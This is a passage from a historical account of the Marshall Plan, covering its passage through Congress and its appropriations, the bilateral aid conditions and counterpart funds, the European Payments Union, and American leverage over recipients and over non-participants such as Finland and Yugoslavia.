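The communists took power in Prague in late February 1948, and Vandenberg mentioned the takeover near the start of his speech on 1 March. Masaryk, the Czechoslovak foreign minister, was found dead below his window on 10 March, three days before the Senate voted. Herbert Hoover, the former Republican president, had written to Vandenberg in January to oppose the bill, but on 24 March he told the Speaker of the House that the plan might become "a major dam against Russian aggression" and was worth the chance, according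 to the George C. Marshall Foundation's *Support for the Passage of the Economic Cooperation Act of 1948*.

The coup in Czechoslovakia probably strengthened an existing majority for the plan by winning over doubters like Hoover and making it harder to vote for a smaller one. Opposition in the polls had already shrunk by December 1947, and Vandenberg said his committee had written the bill's warning about Europe two weeks before his speech. Stalin had tightened his hold on Eastern Europe partly because of the American offer, and this helped Truman get Congress to fund it.

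Robert Taft of Ohio, a leading conservative, moved on 12 March to cut the first year's money to $4 billion. Fascinating Politics' *How They Voted* (2026) gives the votes by party, but its count of Senate Democrats in favour of the bill is two too low. Papers Past's *U.S. Senate Passes Aid Bill for Europe*, a newspaper report from the time, has the right number.

| Vote, March 1948 | Total | Republicans | Democrats |
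|---|---|---|---|
| Senate, Taft's cut to $4 billion | 31–56 | 23–24 | 8–32 |
| Senate, passage | 69–17 | 31–13 | 38–4 |
| House, passage | 329–74 | 171–61 | 158–11 |

The two remaining votes against the bill in the House came from the American Labor Party, which sympathised with the Soviet Union. Most other opponents were Midwestern Republicans. Most Senate Republicans accepted the plan, though nearly half had backed Taft's cut to its funding. Taft himself voted for the bill in the end. The House approved the final text on 2 April by 318 to 75, according to Voteview's *80th Congress > House > Vote 109*, and Truman signed it the next day.

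### Clauses for shipowners, millers and farmers

The administration also traded favours, which the Congressional Research Service calls "pork", for votes. Several parts of the *Foreign Assistance Act of 1948* addressed the objections of Americans who might have fought the plan, though nobody can match particular votes to particular clauses.

The act helped American shipowners and sailors by reserving at least half the tonnage of goods bought in the United States for American ships, if they were available at market rates. It also helped American millers by requiring that at least 25 of every 100 tons of American wheat the ECA gave away be shipped as flour ground in the United States. This kept the bran in the country as livestock feed and left European mills with less grain to grind.

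The plan gave American farmers an outlet for crops they could not otherwise sell. When the Secretary of Agriculture declared a crop in surplus, the ECA normally had to buy it in the United States, and the Secretary could pay up to half the price from his department's funds. The ECA was also supposed to buy each type of the crop roughly in proportion to its share of the surplus, so a European government might be offered the grade that America had too much of.

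Consumers and manufacturers worried about shortages and rising prices. Congress told the administrator to buy in ways that spared scarce American supplies, and to get oil abroad as far as possible. Vandenberg assured senators that Europe would get no scrap metal and, for at least two years, no meat that Americans wanted. The House also put the European programme in one bill with aid to Greece, Turkey and China, so a member who wanted to help the Chinese Nationalists had to vote on Europe at the same time. The House version also included Spain, according to Papers Past's *U.S. Aid Bill*.

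These clauses made the aid somewhat less useful to Europe but left the basic grant in place. In June, *Public Law 793* (1948) provided the money and added more restrictions. It capped American exports of farm machinery to the recipients at $75 million. It also barred the ECA from buying wool elsewhere until it had used up a government corporation's stock of over 240 million pounds, half of which was of a grade that nobody in the United States would buy.

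### The cut of June 1948

John Taber, a New York Republican, chaired the House Appropriations Committee, which had not written the act and did not feel bound by its figures. On 3 June he proposed $4 billion for the ECA. With the $1 billion set aside for loans and guarantees, and $55 million already spent as interim aid, that made $5.055 billion, about 5 percent less than Congress had authorised. But Taber also stretched the period from twelve months to fifteen, which cut the monthly rate by almost a quarter, from $442 million to $337 million. Vandenberg had changed the period too, in March, when he made the plan look cheaper by shortening it.

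His committee had some good arguments. Europe's harvest was likely to be far better than assumed in the estimates, and Germany alone expected five million more tons of potatoes. More than $2 billion of earlier American aid and credit to the participating countries was still unspent. Officials admitted that nobody could state Europe's needs to within a billion dollars. The committee also objected to giving countries money to pay interest on their existing debts to the United States.

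The House passed the cut in early June. Marshall protested that it would change the programme from one "of reconstruction to one of mere relief", according to the Gisborne Herald's *House Approves Reduced Aid Programme* (1948). The smaller sum could feed Europe, but machinery would have to wait. In London, The Spectator's *Mr. Taber versus The World* predicted that the two houses would repair the main damage but that some of the petty restrictions might survive, and the cap on farm machinery did.

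Vandenberg led the fight against the cuts in the Senate. The Gisborne Herald's *Congress Virtually Removes Cuts in European Aid Plan* (1948) reported that he compared the reduced programme to throwing a 12-foot rope to a man drowning 15 feet from shore. Negotiators from the two houses at first failed to agree. Early on Sunday 20 June, after an all-night session, the House accepted a compromise by 319 votes to 62. The $4 billion would nominally last fifteen months, but the president could spend it in twelve if the administrator recommended it, which kept Taber's total while allowing Vandenberg's monthly rate. When Truman signed the law on 28 June, he said in a statement published by the Truman Library (1948) that the money was "substantially in accord" with his programme.

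By 2 April 1949 the ECA had committed practically all of the money. On Taber's fifteen-month schedule, funding for the last three months would therefore have had to come out of what it committed in the first twelve. Taber may still have been right about Europe's needs, since an agency with permission to spend will usually do so.

### A four-year programme on yearly money

Each spring the ECA had to persuade Congress again. The House renewed the authorisation in April 1949 by 355 votes to 49, a wider margin than the year before, as Voteview's *81st Congress > House > Vote 43* records. Taber's party had by then lost control of Congress. The appropriation took much longer. Congress's *Public Law 327* (1949) provided $1.074 billion for April to June 1949 and $3.628 billion for the year beginning in July, but it did not become law until 6 October, more than three months after the spring quarter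 had ended.

The House committee praised Hoffman warmly that year and still recommended 15 percent less than the budget request. It also pressed Europeans to cut tariffs and balance their budgets. In June 1950 Truman signed another renewal and asked Congress to appropriate the full amount (Truman Library, 1950). Congress voted $2.25 billion for Europe and then took back $50 million.

| Period | Direct appropriations ($ million) | All funds available to the ECA ($ million) |
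|---|---|---|
| April 1948 to June 1949 | 5,074.0 | 6,220.6 |
| July 1949 to June 1950 | 3,628.4 | 4,060.2 |
| July 1950 to June 1951 | 2,200.0 | 2,254.1 |

Much of this decline was intended, and American officials had said from the beginning that the aid would shrink every year. Congress never refused to pay, but European governments had to plan without knowing that it would keep paying. A government that began a steelworks in 1948 had to commit its own cement and labour that year, even though it might need American machinery in 1949 and 1950 that depended on two more votes in Washington. The act stated that nothing in it was "an express or implied commitment" to give any country aid, and Congress could end the programme early by a resolution that the president could not veto. Yet the recipients had to sign agreements about their budgets, trade and production before they became eligible.

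Vandenberg saw the unfairness and told the Senate that if America demanded steady performance from its friends, it ought to give them steady aid. But he could offer them only a declaration of what the Congress of 1948 intended.

The Korean War, which began in June 1950, changed the aims of later Congresses. The ECA shifted its aid towards rearmament. Aid to Britain was suspended, and within months Ireland, Sweden and Portugal had also left the programme. On 24 May 1951 Truman asked for military, economic and technical aid in a single bill. He proposed to leave the economic part with the ECA, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Congress received the bill with hostility. The encyclopedia entry *Mutual Security Act* describes conservatives such as Taft as alarmed by taxes, deficits and government controls, and angry that Truman had sent troops to Europe.

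The Mutual Security Act of 1951 replaced the Economic Cooperation Administration, which ran the Marshall Plan, with a new agency in charge of all foreign aid. It also added mutual security to the legal purposes of the plan's 1948 act. Aid to Europe now had to further the defence plans of the North Atlantic area while keeping the area's economies stable. In the appropriations for 1952–53, France received $525 million in grants, half for defence and half to support its budget.

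## The conditions attached to the aid and how they were enforced

Recipients had to sign bilateral agreements that would run until at least mid-1953. In the 1948 act, the U.S. Congress listed ten undertakings for these agreements to cover. Negotiators had until early July 1948 to reach an agreement with each country, because after that the ECA could not supply a country without one.

The OEEC countries negotiated jointly in Washington and settled on a master text for each government to adapt, as Sir Stafford Cripps, the British Chancellor of the Exchequer, told Parliament on 29 June 1948, according to the parliamentary record, Hansard (1948). Italy had signed its version in Rome the day before, and the United Nations Treaty Series published it as *Economic Co-operation Agreement* (1948). The promises in the Italian agreement vary a good deal in strength.

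| Italy's undertaking | Terms |
|---|---|
| Stabilise the currency, keep a valid exchange rate, balance the budget | "Best endeavors" only, and a note allows deficits over a short period |
| Cooperate to reduce trade barriers | "Best endeavors" only |
| Help the United States obtain scarce raw materials | Firm in principle, but the two governments must agree on prices and quantities, with due regard for Italy's own needs and exports |
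| Report on the economy, on projects and on the use of the aid | Firm, except for minor projects and commercial secrets |
| Deposit lire to match the grants | Firm, with a formula for the amount |
| Spend those lire only on agreed purposes | Firm, and the United States can refuse |

The weakest wording thus covered the economic policies that Washington cared about most. Cripps told Parliament that the British government was "the sole judge of how it shall use its best endeavours", and that the clause mostly meant continuing what Britain was already doing. He was reassuring members who disliked American supervision, and he did not mention the ECA's power to stop the aid. The act required Hoffman to consider how well a country was keeping its promises when he set the size and form of its aid. If a country was breaking its agreement, he had to end its aid, including deliveries already scheduled,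 unless he judged that a milder remedy would work better, an exception broad enough to let him overlook almost any violation.

Stopping all aid was also a clumsy way to settle a dispute over a budget deficit, because it would have hurt the people the plan was meant to feed and the governments it was meant to keep in office. The ECA therefore relied more on its control of the matching deposits, which it could exercise month by month.

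Some conditions applied outside Europe. The United States wanted to depend less on the Soviet Union for strategic metals, and Grünbacher (2012) thinks in *Cold-War Economics* that Washington aimed the raw materials clause mainly at the British and French colonies. Britain's colonies could join its agreement with the United States, and Washington could reconsider Britain's aid if the more important ones stayed out. Britain also agreed to give West German goods the same tariff treatment as goods from its most favoured trading partners for two and a half years.

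West Germany, which signed its own agreement in 1949, accepted harsher terms than the other recipients. Its aid counted as a debt to the United States, and it had to support West Berlin and mine and export more coal from the Ruhr, its main industrial region. It was still under partial occupation and in no position to bargain.

### How a counterpart fund worked

Suppose that the ECA gave Italy $100 million worth of wheat, and that the exchange rate was 625 lire to the dollar.

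1. The ECA paid the American suppliers and shippers $100 million. At $100 a ton delivered, Italy received a million tons.
2. The Italian government sold the wheat to millers for lire.
3. The United States notified Italy of the dollar cost. Italy then deposited 62.5 billion lire in a special account at the Bank of Italy.
4. The United States could spend 5 percent of the deposit, 3.125 billion lire or $5 million, for its own purposes.
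5. Italy proposed uses for the other 95 percent, 59.375 billion lire, and could draw on it once the United States agreed.

The size of the deposit depended on the wheat's cost in dollars and the exchange rate, whatever the millers paid for it. If the government kept bread cheap by selling the wheat at 50,000 lire a ton, it collected 50 billion lire and had to find the other 12.5 billion elsewhere. At 500 lire to the dollar, the deposit would have been only 50 billion, so a government that overvalued its currency would have put less money under American control. The agreement therefore used the rate Italy had agreed with the International Monetary Fund. If there was no such rate, or if Italy used several rates for imports, the two governments had to negotiate one.

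A counterpart fund gave American officials a say over money that Italians had already paid for their bread, but it brought no extra goods into the country. The lire could not push up prices while they sat in the account, but they went back into circulation when the government spent them. The ECA therefore had to consider inflation as well as a project's merits each time it approved a release.

American influence over spending was weaker than these rules suggest. If Italy already meant to spend 60 billion lire of tax revenue on railways, it could propose the railways to the ECA, pay for them out of the fund, and use the taxes for something the Americans would have refused. The need for American approval changed a government's spending only when the government lacked its own money for the project.

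### The 5 percent and the CIA

The American share paid for the ECA's offices in Europe and for scarce materials. By August 1951 the agency had committed more than $160 million for such purposes, mostly in European colonies, according to the Congressional Research Service. It helped develop mines for nickel in New Caledonia, bauxite in Jamaica and chromite in Turkey. It also spent a little on publicity, including a seven-carriage exhibition train that drew some six million visitors as it toured Western Europe.

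Part of the share went to the new Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). Grünbacher writes that, with Truman's approval, most of the money became a fund of $200 million a year for covert operations, particularly in France and Italy. That figure is probably too high. Recipients had deposited about $8.6 billion in counterpart by the end of 1951, and 5 percent of that is $430 million for the whole life of the plan. Subtracting the $160 million spent on materials and administration leaves about $270 million, which would have lasted less than a year and a half at $200 million a year. Grünbacher finds the main book on the subject vague and at times confused about how the money moved, so the total is unreliable.

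Taxpayers and consumers in the recipient countries had supplied this money. An Italian who bought bread made from American wheat was unknowingly helping to fund CIA operations in Italy. The arrangement suited the CIA because it needed local currency and the agreement let American officials spend the 5 percent without asking the Italian government to approve each purpose.

### Four countries, four uses

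By the end of 1951 the ECA had approved the use of about $7.6 billion of the $8.6 billion, and as much as $1 billion never left the accounts. Governments used about $2 billion to reduce debt and invested $4.8 billion. Nearly two-fifths of the investment went into power, transport and communications. France accounted for half of the money used for production, and France, West Germany and Italy together accounted for 80 percent.

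Britain used its fund to pay off government debt. Its economy was already running close to capacity, so spending the pounds would have raised prices, while cancelling debt kept them out of circulation. Repaying debt also left the ECA with very little to supervise, because Britain had no list of projects to submit. This let British ministers keep American officials out of their investment plans while fully complying with the rules.

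France put most of its fund into the Monnet Plan, the programme of industrial modernisation that Jean Monnet had drawn up before the aid began, and the ECA approved of the plan. But the French also used what Grünbacher calls "shrewd accounting" to support the general budget, which the rules did not allow. In 1952 Congress extended American control to money that borrowers in the recipient countries had repaid into the funds, and Grünbacher suspects that frustration with France was one reason.

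In West Germany the ECA kept much tighter control. It released no counterpart for investment until September 1949, to hold down inflation after the currency reform of 1948. The ECA and the American military government refused money to rebuild the ball-bearing factories at Schweinfurt, a priority for the Germans, because they feared the factories' military use. Factories that the Allies had partly dismantled could not get loans until 1951–52. Most of the money the ECA released went through the Kreditanstalt für Wiederaufbau, a new public bank that lent where commercial banks would not. Berger and Ritschl (1995), in *Germany and the Political Economy of the Marshall Plan, 1947-1952*, report that counterpart made up 5.8 percent of fixed investment in West Germany in 1949, 7.8 percent in 1950 and 2.1 percent in 1952. Its share of long-term finance was larger, almost 22 percent in 1949.

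Those loans mattered most in electricity, where the government held prices down and private lenders stayed away. Berger and Ritschl point out that the ECA was therefore subsidising an industry that price controls had made unprofitable. Because borrowers repaid the bank, the German fund kept growing after the plan ended and reached DM 23 billion by 1997. The United States had a nominal say over it until the end of 1960.

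In Italy the usual quarrel was reversed. The ECA wanted the government to spend more on development, while Italian ministers feared inflation and wanted to build up reserves. Early in 1949 the agency published a study of Italy that criticised the government's caution. Barry Machado's *Implementing the Marshall Plan*, published by the George C. Marshall Foundation, describes the ECA's central problem there as developing the country quickly against the will and fears of a friendly government. The ECA's power to refuse to release lire was useless for this purpose, because the government did not want to spend them.

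### Paying Europeans to cooperate

Congress also wanted the recipients to integrate their economies. Under the 1948 act, American aid was to continue only as long as the countries cooperated with one another. In April 1949 Congress restated the policy in *An Act to amend the Economic Cooperation Act of 1948*, pointing to the advantages Americans enjoyed from a large home market without internal trade barriers.

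This was one reason the ECA had asked the OEEC to recommend how to divide the money. Each country would have to defend its request before the others, and the organisation would gain some authority because dollars depended on its advice. That worked for about a year. In 1949 the members could not agree and left the division to Robert Marjolin, the OEEC's secretary-general, and Baron Snoy, the Belgian who chaired its council. The members kept the same percentages the following year. Fixed shares ended the bickering but also removed most of the reason for governments to examine one another's plans.

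On 31 October 1949, Hoffman called on the OEEC's council in Paris to create a single large market in Western Europe, without import quotas or obstacles to payment and eventually without tariffs. He wanted a programme for it early in 1950, and he could remind the council that Congress would soon vote on the next year's aid. Cripps replied that Britain could not integrate its economy with the continent's in ways that conflicted with its responsibilities to the Commonwealth, and Britain continued to receive more aid than any other country.

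Hoffman had more success with payments. Trade inside Europe ran through about two hundred bilateral agreements, each meant to balance two countries' purchases from one another. *Multilateralizing Trade and Payments in Postwar Europe* (Oatley 2001) explains that this held trade back because a country that had used up its credit with a partner had to pay in gold or dollars or stop buying. France stopped importing from Belgium altogether in late 1947.

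Clearing debts among several countries could free much of that credit. In Oatley's example, Britain owes Italy $6 million, Italy owes Belgium $6 million, and Britain owes Belgium $5 million. These debts total $17 million. If Italy pays Belgium with its claim on Britain, the only debt left is the $11 million that Britain owes Belgium.

Yet governments were slow to try clearing. The first clearing in 1948 cancelled $1.7 million out of a possible $278.9 million. Countries in surplus, such as Belgium, feared exchanging good claims for claims on countries that had no dollars. Countries in deficit, such as Britain, feared losing the freedom to switch to a supplier who would give them credit. The Europeans had asked in 1947 for American money to start a clearing union, but American officials resisted for more than two years. The officials thought European governments would import more if they expected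 America to cover their deficits. They also feared that a country which could earn dollars by selling to its neighbours would try less hard to sell to the United States.

They changed their minds in 1950. The European Payments Union (EPU) began work that year with $350 million of American capital. Each member had a quota, divided into five equal parts. A country in deficit borrowed the first part in full, then paid 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent of the later parts in gold or dollars, and paid everything in gold or dollars once its quota ran out. A country in surplus lent the first part to the union and received half of the rest in gold or dollars. With a quota of $500 million, the payments would look like this:

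| Total deficit or surplus ($ million) | Debtor has paid in | Creditor has received | Shortfall in the union |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| 300 | 60 | 100 | 40 |
| 400 | 120 | 150 | 30 |
| 500 | 200 | 200 | 0 |

The shortfall could be much larger when many small debtors faced one large creditor. If five countries with this quota each ran a deficit of $100 million, they would pay nothing, but a country with the matching $500 million surplus would be due $200 million. The American capital covered such differences. The ECA calculated that if these rules had applied from October 1948 to March 1950, creditors would have received $535.5 million instead of $152 million, and debtors would have paid $106 million instead of $152 million.

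Both groups therefore did better than under the old system, at American expense. The rising scale also addressed part of the American worry, because a country that stayed in deficit had to pay a growing share of it in gold and would eventually have to change its policies.

The United States did not get the control it wanted over the union. It had proposed a managing board that could decide on members' economic policies by majority vote. The Europeans accepted majority voting on the board but required the OEEC's committees to approve its decisions unanimously, so every government kept a veto. The United States was not an OEEC member and had no vote there. Britain also got an assurance that the ECA would consider giving it extra dollars if other countries' large holdings of pounds caused it unexpected losses through the union.

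Trade within Europe still became freer. OEEC members had removed half of their quota restrictions by the end of 1949 and three-quarters by February 1951, though they could bring quotas back in a crisis and kept many restrictions on American goods. Oatley argues that the American money did more than a cash reward for signing would have, because it paid for rules under which both debtors and creditors gained. The payments union lasted better than most of the other conditions. Its members renewed it every two years, long after Marshall aid had ended, and closed it when their currencies became convertible.

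### Italy's election and the Dutch war in Indonesia

Marshall made the plan's best-known threat before any recipient had signed an agreement. Italy was to vote on 18 April 1948, and the communists and socialists were running together. In a speech at Berkeley, California, on 19 March, Marshall said that if Italians elected a government hostile to the recovery programme, the United States would have to conclude that Italy had chosen to do without the programme's benefits. The Christian Democrats of Prime Minister Alcide De Gasperi won 48.5 percent of the vote and a majority in the lower house. The communists and socialists won 31 percent, down from a combined share of almost 40 percent in 1946.

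Nobody can tell how many votes the warning changed, because the Catholic Church also campaigned hard against the left, Italian Americans sent letters home, and the coup in Prague two months before the election had frightened many voters. The CIA secretly paid for part of the Christian Democrats' campaign, but it could not have used the 5 percent, which Italy did not agree to set aside until ten weeks after the election.

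The threat was believable because Washington would have lost little by carrying it out. A communist-led government would probably have refused the plan anyway, and the US Congress would not have funded one. Threats against De Gasperi's government were less believable, because cutting its aid would have helped the communists whom the plan was supposed to keep out. Italian ministers knew this, and when the ECA later threatened them with a loss of aid for failing to adopt programmes it had recommended, they continued to follow their own financial policy.

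The United States put pressure on the Netherlands over its colonial war in Indonesia. In December 1948 Dutch forces attacked the Indonesian Republic, which had declared independence in 1945, and captured its leaders. The ECA immediately suspended the aid it was sending to Indonesia through the Dutch, but continued the much larger aid to the Netherlands itself. Senator Owen Brewster of Maine proposed stopping that as well until the Dutch obeyed the United Nations, but his proposal did not pass in that form. At the end of March 1949 Dean Acheson, Marshall's successor, warned the Dutch foreign minister that Congress might refuse his country military aid while the dispute continued. The Dutch agreed in May to restore the Republic's government and handed over sovereignty in December.

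The Dutch transfer of sovereignty to Indonesia is the clearest case of a recipient giving up something important after an American threat to its aid, but the threat was only one reason for it. Guerrillas controlled much of the countryside, so the Dutch could take the towns but not govern the country. The UN Security Council had also demanded the transfer. American policy had changed too. During the first Dutch offensive in 1947, Washington had avoided pressing the Dutch hard because it wanted them as partners in Western Europe. After the Indonesian Republic put down a communist revolt in September 1948, American officials could see it as a barrier to communism, and supporting the Dutch came to look like the greater risk.

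### France, Britain and Greece

France received the most detailed supervision but gave up little. The ECA's mission in Paris reviewed French finances every month before recommending whether to release francs from the counterpart fund. In autumn 1948 it held back releases while pressing Henri Queuille's government to raise taxes and restrict credit. But the communists were leading a bitter miners' strike, and a financial crisis might have brought the government down, so the mission released the money before the government had met all its demands.

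By the following summer the reviews had become almost routine. On 26 August 1949 the mission's chief, Bingham, told Washington that French measures against inflation had been inadequate (Bingham, 1949, *The Chief of the ECA Mission in France (Bingham) to the Administrator*). In the same telegram he recommended releasing 27 billion francs for September's investment spending. He asked for an answer within three days, and Washington agreed the same day.

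Bingham reasoned that the harvest and the international monetary situation had turned out worse than the French could have expected when they set their budget. The cabinet had also surprised him the previous Saturday by tightening credit and allowing in more consumer goods, despite protests from French business interests. He worried that the government underestimated workers' anger over prices. The monthly review may have encouraged the cabinet's measures even without a refusal of funds. But French ministers could see that poor results did not stop the money, as long as they showed some effort and reminded the Americans who would benefit if the government fell.

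Britain had less need of such arguments. No communist party threatened to take power there, but American officials depended on Britain as their main military and diplomatic partner, and much of the world's trade used the pound. For months in 1949, American officials urged Britain to devalue the pound. British ministers resisted until September, when the country was rapidly losing its gold and dollar reserves. The Congressional Research Service concludes that the United States could do little about exchange rates, though it had more influence on less sensitive matters. British governments also refused to join a customs union with the continent. The ECA did not cut Britain's aid over either refusal.

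Greece was far more dependent on aid, and there the ECA did carry out a threat. The communist insurgency had made American officials cautious at first. Machado describes the mission giving priority to the war effort until the insurgents' defeat in October 1949, and spending about half of all counterpart funds on refugees. One mission chief dealt with seven governments in fifteen months. In April 1950 the ECA withheld aid to force the Greek government to act on its domestic problems. By then the war had been over for six months, and withholding aid no longer risked a communist takeover.

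The mission also used rewards. It paid for most of a $100 million national electricity system, which a few American officials saw mainly as a way to get the Greek government to cooperate on other matters. Penalties could be lighter in minor disputes. In West Germany, the ECA reportedly withheld aid until the national railway agreed to balance its budget, a demand unlikely to bring down a government.

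Switzerland belonged to the OEEC but needed no dollars for itself, so it refused to sign a bilateral agreement. In July 1949 its dispute with Washington over the terms of its participation blocked negotiations on a European payments agreement, according to *Organization for European Economic Cooperation* (1949), a report in the journal *International Organization*. The Americans had no aid to withhold from the Swiss, and they needed Switzerland in the scheme because it was one of the few European countries that sold more to its neighbours than it bought.

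## Finland, Yugoslavia and the neutral states

Switzerland could turn down an American treaty because it didn't need American money, but other governments wanted the money and could not, or would not, side with the United States. By the deadline of 10 July 1947, fourteen of the 22 governments that Britain and France had invited to Paris had accepted and eight had refused, according to Papers Past's *Boycott By Eastern Europe*, a newspaper report from that week. The fourteen included Sweden, Switzerland and Ireland, which had stayed neutral in the war, and Austria, where Soviet troops still occupied the east. Finland and Yugoslavia refused, yet both had American credits by the end of 1949.

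### Finland: a public refusal and American loans

Finland had fought the Soviet Union alongside Germany until an armistice in 1944, and it owed Moscow $300 million in reparations, payable in goods. It had signed a peace treaty in February 1947, but the Soviet Union had not ratified it, and Soviet officers of the Allied Control Commission were still supervising the country from Helsinki.

President Juho Paasikivi read about Marshall's offer in the newspapers and thought Finland should accept it, as did Finnish exporters. *СССР и вынужденный отказ Финляндии от плана Маршалла* (Rupasov 2018), a Russian study of Finland's forced refusal, follows events from 4 July, when the invitation arrived. The next day the Soviet envoy, Aleksandr Abramov, handed over a note criticising the plan, but the Finnish foreign minister came away thinking that Finland could do as it liked. The cabinet debated the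 invitation on 7 and 8 July without reaching agreement. Its draft reply accepted the invitation but put off a final decision until the full agenda was known.

On 8 July Prime Minister Mauno Pekkala, who belonged to the communist-led People's Democratic League, had General Savonenkov of the Control Commission to dinner. Savonenkov told him that Moscow expected Finland to stay away from Paris, and that the Finnish public must not learn of the message. Paasikivi distrusted Pekkala and suspected a trick by the Finnish communists, so he sent two ministers to ask Abramov. Abramov confirmed the message and said that Moscow would regard attendance as a hostile act.

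Most ministers then gave up on accepting. A majority of parliament's foreign affairs committee still wanted to send an economic delegation, and Paasikivi held out until 11 July. Moscow radio apparently announced the refusal before the cabinet took its final vote that afternoon. Finland replied that the peace treaty had not yet settled the country's international position, and Soviet diplomats in Helsinki complained that this left a loophole for working with the West later.

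Savonenkov did not need to name a penalty, because the Finns knew that Moscow could delay the peace treaty and refuse to ease the reparations. According to the newspaper report, communist leaders in Budapest made similar threats openly, warning that the Russians would also stop returning prisoners of war and confiscate more livestock.

The Finns soon cooperated quietly with the programme they had declined. The British Foreign Office asked them to estimate their forest industry's exports for 1948 to 1951 and promised not to name the source in the conference records. Johan Nykopp, who headed the Finnish foreign ministry's trade department, supplied the figures and mentioned how much coal and coke Finland needed. In October the head of the Export-Import Bank, an American government bank that lends foreigners money to buy American goods, visited Helsinki. Finland signed several credit agreements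 that month.

In February 1948, as the communists were taking power in Prague, Stalin proposed a military treaty to Finland. Press' *Finnish Reply to Mr Stalin* (1948) reported that the Agrarian Party, with about a quarter of the seats in parliament, advised Paasikivi not to negotiate. The Liberals feared that a pact would make Finland look like a member of a bloc and damage its trade. Paasikivi negotiated anyway. According to Country Studies, an American reference series, the treaty of 6 April provided for military cooperation only if Germany or a German ally tried to attack Finland or the Soviet Union through Finnish territory. Even then, the two governments had to consult and negotiate first.

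Two days later Pekkala told Molotov that American credit had probably come to an end. In fact Washington was waiting. In the July election the People's Democratic League lost 13 seats, and the new government did not include it. The Export-Import Bank lent Finland money for cotton in September, and in November it granted $10 million, half of what the Finns had asked for, at 3.5 percent interest. State Department officials had disagreed about the November loan. The northern European desk wanted the World Bank to lend instead, because the World Bank was less likely to be drawn into a dispute with Moscow. Other officials doubted that Moscow would see any difference between the two lenders, and disliked lending to a country that might end up behind the Iron Curtain.

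*Credits of Export-Import Bank to Finland, 1945-48* (Heikkilä, 1982) explains how American officials tried to keep their dollars out of Soviet hands. American loans had in effect paid for German reparations after the First World War, and Washington did not want to repeat that. In 1945 officials cut a Finnish request for iron and steel from 98,725 tons to 50,000, and they directed later credits to timber and paper, which Finland sold to the West. American officials understood that these credits still supported reparations indirectly, because Finland used its timber earnings to buy materials for the metal goods it delivered as reparations.

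The bank set no explicit political conditions. The Finnish negotiator reported several hints in 1946–47 that socialist policies might end the credits, but Heikkilä found no evidence of a demand to keep communists out of the government. He concludes that Washington never used its money to coerce Finland and kept the sums modest to avoid alarming Moscow. The bank had authorised $135 million for Finland by the end of 1948, a total that appears to include loans from 1939 and 1940. Norway, with a smaller population, had $61 million from the bank, but it also received $255 million from the Marshall Plan, mostly in grants.

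Refusing the plan also hurt Finland's exports. Nykopp complained to Soviet trade officials in 1949 that Finnish pulp was losing its market in western Germany to Canadian pulp, which the Marshall Plan paid for and which sold at much lower prices. The Soviet Union had to compensate Finland. In 1948 it halved the reparations Finland still owed, a concession worth about $75 million. In June 1949 it arranged a three-way trade. Finland sent the Soviet Union 80 million roubles' worth of goods, mainly timber houses, the Soviet Union sent Poland goods of the same value, and Poland sent Finland coal in payment. A smaller deal with Czechoslovakia worked the same way. The Soviet share of Finnish trade rose from 13 percent in 1949 to 23 percent in 1953. Rupasov thinks that compensating Finland eventually became a serious burden for Moscow.

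### Yugoslavia: aid for a communist who had broken with Stalin

Of the eight countries that refused in July 1947, Yugoslavia did so most angrily. Josip Broz Tito's communist government objected that Britain and France had set up the organisation without consulting it, and predicted interference in its internal affairs. On 28 June 1948, the Cominform expelled the Yugoslav party after Tito resisted Soviet control. The Soviet bloc then cut off trade, including the coke that Yugoslavia had been getting from Poland and Czechoslovakia.

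Washington took months to respond, and its first steps involved hardly any aid. The State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Embassy in Yugoslavia* (1949), a telegram of 25 February from Dean Acheson, explains the reasoning. The United States wanted Tito's example to keep weakening the Soviet sphere, but a trade boycott might soon bring him down. Pressing him to relax his dictatorship would only make it easier for the Cominform to overthrow him. Washington would therefore loosen export controls for Yugoslavia, and the western occupation zones of Germany would sign a trade agreement with it. The ECA was also ready to pay for Yugoslav copper and lead supplied to OEEC countries, so Marshall Plan dollars could reach a country that had denounced the plan.

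Tito was supporting the communist guerrillas in Greece, whom the Greek government was fighting with American aid. Acheson did not want to make him choose between the guerrillas and American trade at the start, so he told the ambassador to raise the issue only after the Yugoslavs had seen concrete benefits from trade. Tito closed the Greek border in July 1949. He had received little from the Americans by then, but he may have expected more. The Greek communists had also sided with Moscow against him, which gave him a separate reason to abandon them.

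Louis Johnson, the Secretary of Defense, opposed the policy for months. According to TIME's *A Little Closer*, he and his military advisers saw no point in selling a $3 million steel-rolling mill to a potential enemy. Truman sided with Acheson, who argued that a few favours would help keep Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union apart, and that the mill would take at least a year to deliver, by which time the US government would know more about Tito.

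The *Department of State Policy Statement* (September 1949) advised against making political concessions a condition of economic aid. It acknowledged that democracy in Yugoslavia was out of reach for the time being and set the nearer goal of helping Tito's government survive, which would show other communist parties what they might gain by following him.

After a drought in 1950, Western aid to Yugoslavia grew from small credits into a rescue. By the end of that year the United States had provided $121 million, Britain $48 million and France $4 million, according to the State Department's *Final Report of the Tripartite Official Conversations Concerning Economic Aid to Yugoslavia* (1951). Yugoslavia's foreign debt stood at $182 million, nearly as much as its exports in 1949. The three governments planned for a Yugoslav payments deficit of up to $265 million over the eighteen months to June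 1952. Yugoslavia already had $140 million towards it, and the three would cover the remainder, up to $125 million, with grants: about $81 million from the United States (65 percent), $29 million from Britain (23 percent) and $15 million from France (12 percent).

The three governments attached substantial economic conditions. They wanted Yugoslavia to supply trade and payments data and to show that it was trying to balance its accounts. They also wanted it to trim its investment programme, since people were already consuming so little that cutting consumption further might threaten the regime. They could withhold money, refuse export licences or hold back scarce goods. But their officials warned against pressing too hard on a government so proud of its independence, and advised presenting the plan as open to change. They also wanted to avoid any appearance that NATO was responsible for the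 aid. They would ask other NATO members to contribute through the alliance's own channels, without telling the Yugoslavs.

The ECA paid out some of this money itself. Press' *Assistance to Jugoslavs* (1951) reported that in August 1951 the agency allocated $29.8 million for cotton, coke and steel, the first American instalment of a joint $50 million package. Yugoslavia was still not a member of the OEEC.

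American military aid to Yugoslavia soon exceeded economic aid such as food and steel. TIME's *Come Back, Little Tito* puts economic aid at about $500 million and military aid, including Sherman tanks and jet aircraft, at nearly $1 billion. In 1953 Tito signed a pact with Greece and Turkey, both NATO members, but did not join NATO. The United States still gained militarily, and Laković and Tasić's *In NATO's Backyard* lists a more secure southern flank for the alliance among the benefits.

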